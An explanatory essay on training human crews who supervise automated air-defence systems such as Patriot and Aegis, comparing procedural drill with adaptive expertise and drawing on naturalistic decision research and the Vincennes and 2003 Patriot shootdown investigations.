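# Adaptive expertise and procedural drill in training the supervisors of automated weapons

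## What supervisors of automated weapons do, and two ways to train them

Air-defence systems such as the U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's shipborne Aegis find aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them, and can fire on them with very little human action. Their crews watch what the computer does, approve or stop its engagements, and are supposed to notice when it is wrong. They may have only seconds to catch a mistake, and one they miss can kill a friendly aircrew or let a missile reach the people the system protects.

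There are two broad ways to train people for this work. In drill, trainees practise a fixed sequence of actions until they can do it quickly and reliably. In training for system knowledge, they learn how and why the system produces its outputs and where it fails, as distinct from which controls to use. Any real course includes some of each, so the debate is mostly about how much of each to teach, in what order, and how much training time and how many people this takes.

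### The Patriot crew

A Patriot battery fights from its engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck with a crew of three. The crew consists of a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator, and only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automated system (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, 2019). The officer usually makes the firing decision with the assistant's support (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, 2017). Once the officer authorises a shot, an enlisted operator launches the missile (U.S. Army, *MOS 14E*, 2019). These sources are several years old, and newer versions of the system may divide the work differently.

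A senior tactical control assistant told AFCENT, the U.S. air command for the Middle East, that the radar detects, identifies, classifies and tracks objects and guides the missiles. The crew's remaining job is to judge whether they may engage a given track, which is the system's running record of one object in the air. They work from symbols on a display, figures for the object's movement, status messages and alerts, and they can talk to other units, but they never see the object itself. The display also depends on the system's operating mode, so an operator who does not know the current mode can misread it.

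The mode also determines how the crew can stop a shot. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator vetoes the launch. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, puts the time for a veto at about 15 seconds. The two modes are neighbouring steps on a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan, an engineer, helped to devise, but if the crew does nothing, a missile launches only in automatic mode. The paper adds that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode around the time of the 2003 Iraq war. They had a reason to, since ballistic missiles arrive very fast and Patriot engaged them successfully in that mode in both Gulf wars.

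Sheridan calls this kind of work supervisory control. A person monitors and directs a computer that runs the process, and steps in when needed. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) trace the idea to space flight. Signals to a distant craft took minutes or hours, so Sheridan suggested dividing control between people on the ground and a computer on board. In his scheme, people plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from what happened. For air defence, Drzymala and colleagues state that the supervisor must also choose settings that suit the mission and adapt them when conditions change. The work therefore starts well before a doubtful track appears. Hawley and Mares (2007) argue in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that supervisory control is effective only if soldiers, not the system, make the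 final firing decisions.

The combat information center of an Aegis warship does similar work with many more people. Separate operators watch the air picture, check identities and handle communications, and they report to a tactical action officer and the ship's captain. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Navy researchers concluded that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

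### Automation errors, and what "in time" means

An automation error is a wrong output from the automated system, whatever the cause. The cause still matters to the crew because it determines which check will expose the error.

The software can misclassify an aircraft even when the radar data are correct. A jet's speed, height and descent may also fit the stored profile of a missile, so the software labels it a missile. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that had been mislabeled in this way. In principle, a crew member who knows something about how a real missile of that type flies can catch the error from the display alone, by comparing the label with the way the track is moving.

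An error is harder to notice when the software is computing correctly on bad input. Cummings and colleagues describe false targets that appear on Patriot screens when several batteries operate close together. Software that tracks and classifies one of these false targets is working as designed, and the screen may show nothing inconsistent. The useful check is to find out from outside the station whether any other radar is tracking the same object.

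Supporting systems can also fail silently. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query to an aircraft, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. If the transponder or the equipment that queries it stops working and no alarm sounds, a friendly aircraft looks the same as one that will not answer. Someone on the crew has to remember that a missing reply can have more than one cause.

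Catching any of these errors is useful only if the crew does it in time. Four steps have to fit into the time left before the weapon fires or the threat arrives:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time left

How long a crew has to correct the system depends on the error. If the system is about to fire on a friend, the crew has until launch, or until the last moment it can still break off the engagement. If the system has dismissed a real missile as harmless, the crew has until the missile is too close to intercept. Vetoing every engagement would protect against only the first error.

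An operator with 15 seconds to veto might need four seconds to notice that a supposed missile is moving oddly and two to work the control (both figures are invented but plausible). That would leave nine seconds for diagnosis and decision, which might be enough to reread the track's speed and height but hardly enough to radio a neighbouring battery and get an answer. Cummings and colleagues also judged 15 seconds too short to sort out false targets and doubts about identity.

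A crew can improve these odds by starting earlier. If they have followed an aircraft for five minutes before the system mislabels it, they have already done much of the diagnosis. Such a crew has what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. Understanding and projecting both depend on a mental model, the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. Hawley and Mares note that people without a good model can manage while everything works but are often at a loss when something unexpected happens.

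### Bainbridge's problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty of supervising automation in process plants and on aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and managers then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly, a task she called impossible. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check it step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should overrule it.

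The conditions of the job also make supervision harder. Even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Manual skill declines without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall quickly only what they recall often. A machine that is nearly always right also gives its supervisor little practice in spotting its errors. This encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's recommendation without checking it against other available evidence.

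Bainbridge drew on existing industrial and laboratory studies but did not run an experiment to test the whole argument. Later writers still treat the problem as open. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* restates the monitoring irony and uses "irony" as Bainbridge did, to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve.

According to the 1983 paper, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training, because operators no longer get practice in their daily work.

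### Routine and adaptive experts

The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise comes from research on how children learn. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) asked why some people who practise a skill for years come to understand it while others only get faster. They called the second group routine experts. Routine experts solve familiar kinds of problem quickly and accurately as long as the materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts are also efficient, but they understand why the procedure works, so they can recognise when it does not fit and use that understanding to work out a response.

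They described how to tell the difference. Someone understands a procedure if they can explain why it works or, failing that, can tell a sound variation from an unsound one or alter the procedure when circumstances change. A farmer who has grown rice through unusual weather and plant disease can usually do this. A hobbyist who has raised many African violets by following instructions, in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control, may not be able to.

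Routine expertise is more useful in their account than its name suggests. Third-graders who took after-school abacus lessons also became faster and more accurate at a related task, written addition and subtraction, and made fewer systematic errors, though they understood carrying and borrowing no better than before.

Hatano and Inagaki then named three conditions that push practice towards understanding, though they said they were speculating. The task should vary in ways nobody controls, mistakes should do little enough harm that people try variations, and the group around the learner should value knowing why over answering promptly. A missile crew's daily work seems to meet these conditions poorly, because automation removes much of the variation, a mistake on the live system can kill, and military units prize a prompt response. If the speculation is right, years of ordinary duty will mostly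 produce routine experts, and adaptive expertise will need training designed for it.

### A launcher and a doubtful track

Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, classified actions rather than the people Hatano and Inagaki had classified. Hawley and colleagues applied his scheme to air defence. Skill-based performance runs smoothly without conscious control, as when an experienced operator types a command. Rule-based performance follows a stored rule or procedure for what to do when a given cue appears. Knowledge-based performance begins when no rule applies, and the person has to work out what is going on, set a goal and plan from a mental model of the system. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance shifts with practice, so a veteran does without thinking what a beginner does by consciously following steps.

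A crew setting up a launcher positions it, levels it, connects it, checks it and reports it ready. The whole battery can be ready to engage within an hour of arrival. The order of the steps hardly changes from one site to the next, each step has a visible result, and the crew can repeat a step that fails. Nearly all of this work is skill-based or rule-based, and repetition is the right way to teach it.

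Suppose an officer and an assistant are assessing a track that the system has labelled a missile. Its speed fits the label, but its height does not quite. It gives no IFF reply, which is consistent with a missile but also with a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. The neighbouring battery has not reported anything. Operating the console is still skill-based work, and following the identification checklist is rule-based. But the checklist cannot settle a disagreement between its own checks, so the crew has seconds to do the knowledge-based work of judging which source is more likely to be wrong, and why.

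Hawley and Mares argue that the Army taught the second job much as it taught the first. They warn against confusing the ability to operate equipment with the ability to use it to meet a mission objective.

### The dispute

The first argument for drill is speed. A practised response begins at once and takes little attention, so it should suffer less when fear, noise and several tracks are competing for that attention. Drill also makes responses uniform, which helps when the tactical control officer must take over the assistant's tasks, because two people who know the same sequence can hand over work without discussing it. Finally, drill can let a crew benefit from expert knowledge that its members lack. An engineer who knows about ghost tracks could write a rule that a crew must call battalion before firing on any track that only its own radar holds. The crew could then practise the call until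 it took three seconds, without learning how radars interfere with one another.

That rule catches ghosts but not errors its author did not foresee, and the argument for teaching operators to understand the system starts from this limit. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hawley and Mares make a similar point about the 2003 shootdowns, arguing that the anomalies of that war were only a sample of a larger class, so rehearsing them would not prepare a crew for new ones.

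Understanding the system may still not prepare a crew for a situation it has not rehearsed. Reasoning from a mental model is slow, and a wrong model can be worse than none. Cummings and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, facing hundreds of alarms, settled on wrong hypotheses and ignored information that did not fit. A crew that has learned many ways the system fails may also distrust it when it is right, which could be fatal if a real missile is approaching.

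Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within a few seconds and without warning, only an automatic response will do. If there is slightly more time, heavily practised responses can "buy time", provided the trainers know the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, people can work out what is happening. A supervisor with 15 seconds to use a veto is near the bottom of that range and has too little time to diagnose a problem from scratch. Experienced supervisors may be able to recognise a pattern instead, but only if they have met it before.

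Training can also start with drill and move on to understanding. Hatano and Inagaki's adaptive expert starts with a practised procedure and then asks why it works. Hawley and Mares turn this into a syllabus in which crews first master ordinary air battles, with few ambiguities and no tricks, before moving on to abnormal ones. Graves and colleagues reported that, as of 2017, the training of most air defenders still emphasised technical skill on a particular system over decision-making and problem solving.

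Procedural drill and training for adaptive expertise still compete for simulator hours, and they may also conflict in the habits they teach. If a culture of promptness does discourage people from asking why, trainees in a first stage that rewards only speed will learn habits that the second stage has to undo.

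## Field studies of how experienced commanders decide

Whether a supervisor with 15 seconds can do more than run a drill depends partly on how skilled people decide when time is short. Psychologists had long studied decisions mainly in the laboratory, where they measured how far people's choices departed from probability theory. In the 1980s some researchers began to study experienced people at work instead, including fire officers, naval commanders, nurses and airline pilots. They called this naturalistic decision-making. The American psychologist Gary Klein, one of the field's founders, dates it to a 1989 conference in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008) and recalls that the Vincennes shootdown drew the U.S. Navy's interest.

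The field's main method is the critical decision interview. The researcher asks an experienced person to describe a difficult incident from beginning to end. The two then go back over the story and put the events on a timeline. At each point where the person could have acted differently, the researcher asks what they had noticed, what else they could have done and why they acted as they did.

### The fireground study

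For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) used an early form of this interview with 26 fire officers in Ohio and Indianapolis. The officers averaged 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. They described 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command. In these accounts the researchers found 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have taken a different course.

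The officers hardly ever reported the difficult choices between options that the researchers had expected to hear about. In 127 of the 156 decisions (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. Officers weighed options against one another in only 18 decisions (just under 12%). Eight of those came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was outside the local officers' experience and led them to make many decisions by consultation. In the remaining 11 decisions, the officer had to invent a response.

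One fire chief opened his interview by telling Klein that he did not make decisions and just followed protocol, according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's own training company, ShadowBox Training. But when Klein and colleagues looked for simple rules behind the officers' decisions, they found none that a complete novice could safely have used. "Leave if the roof is about to collapse" is a sound rule, but it helps only someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. At a plastics factory, one officer judged this by how spongy the roof felt underfoot, but all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters.

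This is weaker evidence against drill than it may seem. The researchers admitted that once a rule includes this sort of judgement, they could hardly distinguish following it from recognising a situation. Some decisions also followed explicit procedure, such as calling for more crews when all the available ones were busy. The finding is that the hard part of many rules is knowing when they apply. A missile crew, for example, already knows to hold fire on friendly aircraft but still has to recognise them.

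The 81% figure also depends heavily on the method. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old, and people are often poor at reporting their own mental processes even when their memories are fresh. Because the officers rarely saw any alternatives, the interviewers had to ask for them and sometimes suggested them, including options that only a foolish novice would consider. If an officer had compared two options too quickly to be aware of it, the team would probably have coded the decision as recognition. The team tried to limit its own bias by asking first about deliberate comparison. Its members reviewed one another's coding but did not formally measure agreement between independent coders.

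The researchers also did not score whether the decisions were right or interview novices for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced officers seldom report comparing options, but much weaker evidence that their way of deciding works better than other ways. In a 2008 article, Klein put the usual share of recognition-based decisions at 80% to 90% and noted that other researchers had replicated the result.

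Watching commanders at work would avoid some of the problems of relying on their memory. The fireground team rode along on some calls but decided that serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers ready. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* describes a study that sent two observers to the command posts of a large forest fire, where they followed 17 very experienced commanders. Forest fires last long enough for researchers to reach them, but an automation error in a missile battery may be over in seconds.

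### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team used the interviews to build a model of how the officers made decisions. In this model, called recognition-primed decision, an officer matches the situation to a known pattern and mentally tests the action that the pattern suggests.

In Klein's model, a decision starts with cues, such as the colour of smoke or the speed of a track. The cues bring to mind a pattern, a type of situation the commander knows from many earlier cases. Once the commander recognises the pattern, he or she knows which goals are realistic, which further cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond. Klein calls the predictions "expectancies", and Hawley and Mares, who applied the model to Patriot crews, call the usual response an "action script".

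The expert then tests the script by mental simulation, imagining how the action would play out in this case. If it would nearly work, they adapt it, and if it would fail, they consider the next most typical action. They take the first one that seems good enough.

One officer in the fireground study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He first considered the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and when he imagined moving her into position, he realized it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, after which he tried and failed to think of a simple way to use it differently. Then, less than a minute after he had started, he settled on the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's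 heavy coat, so the woman slipped through hers, and firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The officer had used mental simulation to find the flaws in the first two options, but he missed the flaw in the last because he had not thought about how the belt would fit.

The model covers three kinds of case. In a simple match, the person recognises the situation and acts almost at once. When the situation is unclear, they first diagnose it, either by comparing its features with those of known types or by building a story that would explain what they see. When the situation is clear but the action is risky or complicated, they put most of their effort into testing the action, as in the rescue.

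A supervisor could notice an automation error at two points in this process. One is when events violate an expectancy. At the plastics factory, the officer aimed his hoses at what looked like the source of the smoke. He knew that if he was hitting the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he concluded the fire was further inside. An operator who believes a track is a missile in its final dive should likewise expect it to keep losing height. If it levels off, something is wrong with the label, the height reading or the operator's idea of how that missile flies.

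The other case is when mental simulation fails, meaning the operator tries but cannot imagine how a missile could have produced the track on the screen.

Both depend on a good mental model. A person who does not know how a missile normally flies has no expectations to compare the track with, and can imagine it doing almost anything. Someone with a good model does not necessarily need to know what has gone wrong, though. In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot but unusually quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect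 of the water did not fit together as they usually do.

This case gives some reason to hope that crews can catch errors they have never met. However, only three of the 156 decision points depended on a mismatch of this kind, so the study offers little evidence about the event that matters most to a weapon supervisor. The firefighter could also leave, which was fairly safe even if he was wrong. A missile crew may not have a similarly safe option, because an unnecessary veto can let a real missile through.

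Unlike a fire officer, a supervisor also sees the system's label, which is itself a strong cue. If the label is wrong, an operator who matches on it will quickly and confidently recognise the wrong situation. Noticing a mismatch may not be enough to correct the error. Klein (1993), in an earlier report also called *Naturalistic Decision Making*, observes that people who compare features sometimes consider whether a mismatch is critical or whether they can explain it away. An operator who trusts the system could easily attribute an odd height reading to a noisy radar.

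### Decisions on Aegis ships

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, used critical decision interviews with 31 experienced Navy Aegis personnel to reconstruct 14 real incidents. The incidents contained 183 decisions, of which 103 were about situation assessment, or working out what was going on.

The crews made all 103 situation assessments by feature matching or story building. In feature matching, a person checks what they observe against a type they already know. In story building, they construct an explanation for events that do not fit a familiar type. In the Navy analyses, feature matching accounted for 87% of the exchanges of information involved in situation assessment, and story building accounted for 12%. When the crews chose what to do, 95% of the options came from recognition, and they compared options in 5% of these decisions.

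More than half the decisions were about what was happening, and once a crew had settled that, it seldom compared possible responses. This suggests that courses for supervisors should spend much of their time on interpreting tracks. However, the figures come from the same kind of interview as the fireground study, and they measure how often crews used each strategy rather than how often it gave the right answer. Feature matching may be common because most tracks are ordinary. An automation error is more likely to require building a story, since the features on the screen may support the wrong label.

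Klein's 1993 report describes one Aegis incident in detail. In 1988 a cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling closer and closer. The lead aircraft then locked its fire-control radar on to one of the ships, as a pilot does before launching a missile. This counted as a hostile act and would have given the captain grounds to shoot.

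The cruiser's commander tried to imagine that the F-4 pilots meant to attack, but their behavior didn't fit. They were flying in plain view and giving away their presence with their radars, which they left on even when they circled away from the cruiser. He also knew that the Iranians had trouble maintaining these radars and normally used them as little as possible. Harassment explained their behavior better. He sent radio warnings, broke the radar locks and told his crew to watch for the sharp turn that a fighter makes after releasing a missile. He also set a minimum distance and prepared to fire if the aircraft crossed it. Eventually the F-4s left.

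The commander's decision to hold fire is a good example of adaptive expertise, because an identification checklist would hardly have covered the Iranians' maintenance problems. It also relied on drill, because the warnings, the countermeasures and the preparations to fire all had to work at once if he was wrong. But the uncertainty was about what the pilots intended; the computer had not made a mistake. Klein acknowledges that nobody can say whether holding fire was the right decision, only that it turned out well.

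### A doubtful track with 15 seconds left

The following example compares how long these ways of deciding take. A Patriot battery in automatic mode will fire in 15 seconds unless the operator vetoes the launch. The system has labelled a friendly jet with a failed transponder as a missile, and the jet has just begun to level off. The table gives invented figures for how many seconds each of three operators might need to veto the launch.

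| Step | Drilled check that covers this case | Recognition of an anomaly | Full diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnose | 5 | 2 | 23 |
| Decide | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 32 |
| Result | 6 seconds to spare | 4 seconds to spare | 17 seconds too late |

The drilled operator responds to the alert at once by running through a practised list of checks. This is the fastest method, but the operator will veto the shot only if whoever wrote the drill included a check for levelling off. If the list covers only speed and IFF, both results are consistent with a missile, and the operator will let the system fire on the jet with several seconds to spare.

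The second operator expects the track to keep descending, but it holds its height, which looks more like an aircraft. The operator spends three seconds trying to imagine a missile that would fly this way, can't, and vetoes the launch without knowing why the label is wrong.

The third operator notices the same thing but wants to know the cause. It could be a jet with a dead transponder, a false target or a real missile with a bad height reading, so the operator radios a neighbouring battery and waits for an answer. An officer in the fireground study similarly lost time by going down to inspect a fire in a restaurant's lower basement before ordering hoses. He then had to run back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew.

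With 40 seconds left, all three operators would act in time, and the third would have the best grounds for the decision. With ten seconds left, only the drilled operator would act in time. Recognition also depends on how closely the operator is watching. If the second operator took nine seconds to notice the change in height instead of four, the veto would come at 16 seconds, one second too late. An operator who has stopped watching closely because the system is usually right could easily lose those five seconds.

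The field studies do not establish that recognition is fast enough for supervising automated weapons. The officers estimated that 132 of the 156 fireground decisions took less than a minute, and many took less than 30 seconds, but a supervisor has only 15 seconds to use the veto.

### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for showing how intuition goes wrong, spent several years with Klein trying to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that they mostly agreed. Both held that people develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

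Chess meets both conditions, and the recognition-primed model has passed an experimental test in it. Klein and three colleagues found in 1995 that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance, and other researchers replicated the result in 2003. This supports the claim that skilled people can usually start with the first option that comes to mind, at least in a game with fixed rules and clear results.

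Air defence meets the first condition, reliable cues, fairly well. Aircraft and missiles have to obey the laws of physics, and Kahneman and Klein give warfare as an example of an uncertain environment that still provides such cues. The second condition, enough opportunity to learn those cues, is much harder to meet. According to Hawley and Mares, U.S. Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, so few operators can have learned from many real engagements, let alone from many real errors.

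Operators may learn the wrong lesson from experience. An operator who accepts every label the system assigns will be right nearly every time, and if the system mislabels an aircraft that then flies away unharmed, the crew may never find out. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that mislead people like this. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them.

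They also warn that expertise is usually patchy. Someone can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another without being able to tell where their skill ends, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one. An experienced air defender may therefore read an air battle very well but judge poorly when the software is wrong. If so, crews should give more weight to a specific mismatch on the screen than to how sure they feel.

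Klein's work suggests how operators might learn to spot errors even though they see few of them. He regards recognising that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, as when a doctor realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. This requires having seen a great many normal cases, but perhaps not the particular abnormal one, and operators can see normal tracks every day. It would not help them spot an error that looks normal on the display, such as a false target that moves like a real missile.

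Trainers can also supply the missing cases in a simulator. Kahneman and Klein accept that fire officers learn from virtual experience as well as real fires. Hawley and Mares want trainers to insert abnormal events into air-defence scenarios without warning the trainees. They also want detailed feedback after each exercise, which would show crews clearly whether their judgements were right. Crews often do not get such clear feedback from daily duty.

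Critical decision interviews can help trainers decide what to put in the scenarios. Burke and Hendry discuss using them to build simulation-based assessments for fire officers in *Decision making on the London incident ground*. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Interviews about particular babies revealed a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for new staff.

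A simulator can teach trainees about only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. Hawley and Mares estimate that a group starts to game a scenario after about three uses, so trainers need a steady supply of new ones. Errors also have to be far more common in the simulator than in service, or trainees would hardly ever see one. This higher error rate could teach them to distrust a system that is nearly always right.

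Automation can also weaken the expertise that training builds. In a 1993 report, Klein warned that decision aids can make performance worse if they concentrate on recommending an action and neglect situation assessment. A machine's recommendation also tends to come without the background, such as the action's strengths and weaknesses, that people have when they think of an action themselves. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Software that filters the data before anyone sees them may add to these problems, since new operators who see mostly finished labels have fewer chances to learn the cues behind them.

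In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue that poor implementation combined with inadequate training, not automation by itself, damages skill and situation awareness. If they are right, a simulator could teach some of what the daily job no longer does, provided trainees can see the speed, height and IFF data behind each label and find out afterwards whether the label was correct.

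## Investigations of friendly fire by Patriot and Aegis crews

Air-defence computers record what they detect, so investigators of an accident need not rely only on interviews and the crew's memory. They can compare what the crew believed with what the system showed at the time, and ask whether different training would have helped. They have done this for both Aegis and Patriot, although the public versions of their reports vary greatly in detail.

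### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had the same task as in a friendly-fire case, which was to identify an aircraft they could not see. The shootdown was not strictly friendly fire, though, because that term (or "fratricide" in military reports) means a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

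Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's formal investigation. His team compared the ship's Aegis tapes with testimony from the crew in the combat information center and found that they did not match on most of the details that had made the aircraft look like a fighter.

| Shortly before launch | What the crew reported | What the Aegis system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
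| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| IFF reply | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the type that airliners use |

The airliner had been climbing ever since take-off, inside a commercial air corridor. The radar had measured its flight correctly.

The IFF mistake probably came from how an operator used his equipment. To read a reply, he had to place a marker over the target, and the equipment then picked up replies only from that area. He seems to have left the marker at Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. Fogarty's team thought he had picked up a reply from a military aircraft still on the ground there.

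The mistake about the aircraft's height is harder to explain, because the correct figure was available on the consoles. The investigators blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment". Once crew members had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, they unconsciously interpreted later information to fit an attack. In Klein's terms, they had matched the wrong pattern, and its expectancies then shaped what they thought they saw. The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show height. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its height from a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading.

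Some later analysts think the computer contributed too. The system had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and they say it then gave the old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. If the captain asked about the old number, he may have received an accurate report on that aircraft instead of the airliner. This would not explain the IFF mistake.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is nearly 15 times as long as the 15 seconds a Patriot operator has to veto an engagement, and ample time to check the aircraft's altitude twice. During those minutes he was also directing a gun battle, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the remark but still decided to fire.

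A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker, and he knew that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He made a safe decision without identifying the aircraft as an airliner. This looks like adaptive expertise, but he was not fighting gunboats at the time, so the two captains were not in the same situation.

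The crew of the Vincennes had been through its pre-deployment exercises. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of such complex ships, and the shootdown led to a long research programme on decision training.

Because the system's measurements were right, teaching the crew to distrust automation would not have addressed the main problem. They needed to check one another's spoken reports against the display. A drill could have taught them to do that and to move the IFF marker before every reading. Understanding how the equipment worked could also have helped, because an operator who understood the marker would have seen that a single military reply near a military airfield was weak evidence.

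### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the system itself was wrong. Hawley and Mares report that U.S. Patriot units successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main combat phase, but their other two engagements destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so it appeared to the crew to be heading for their own radar. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board thought the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

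The crew had little evidence to contradict the system's classification of the track as an anti-radiation missile. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use, and the board thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without properly warning the aircrew. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew reached other units through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the friendly aircraft in the area. With about a minute to decide, they followed the rules for self-defence against an anti-radiation missile and fired.

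The British board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Tornado shootdown is strong evidence that a crew can follow its procedure and still kill the people it is supposed to protect, but weaker evidence that a course on how the system works would have saved the aircraft. An operator who knew how loosely the software defined an anti-radiation missile might have watched the track for a few more seconds, but if the missile had been real, that delay could have killed the Patriot crew. Tighter criteria or working IFF might have prevented the shootdown with no change in training.

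On 2 April another battery shot down the F/A-18, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley and Mares write that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former U.S. Army Ranger, gives a somewhat different account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that a track that looked like a ballistic missile, probably a false target, appeared on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready so that they could fire if necessary. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were available, and the missiles hit White's jet.

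If this is right, nobody in the chain deliberately decided to shoot. The crew promptly carried out a routine order, as they had been drilled to do, and the danger came from combining the system's mode with launchers that were ready to fire. A drill could include checking the mode before readying a launcher, but only if someone had foreseen the problem. Someone who understood the modes could have seen that the order was dangerous, but would have had to object before the launchers were ready, because there was almost no time afterwards.

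The U.S. Army's board of inquiry was blunter about training than the British one. It criticised the Patriot crews' preparation for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment", and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The public knows the Army board's words mainly through Army Research Laboratory reports such as the one by Hawley and Mares, who were arguing for better training. Without the board's full reasoning, readers cannot tell how much weight it gave to training compared with software and communications. The board's two criticisms also differ. "Rote drills" is a criticism of the kind of training, whereas a "limited standard" could mean simply that there was too little of it, in which case more hours of the same drills would be one answer.

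The boards' work led Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, to worry that operators were not vigilant, did not seem to understand what their displays were showing and had "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate.

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, also examined Patriot's performance. Its full report is secret, but it released a summary, and Hawley and Mares quote two of its recommendations. One was to move Patriot away from full automation and give operators more awareness and control of engagements. The other was to train crews on confusing and complex scenarios that include abnormal events they had not been told about in advance.

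The public summary also notes that the crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system, which makes sense when a defender expects heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, they met nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, which made trusting the software riskier than it seemed.

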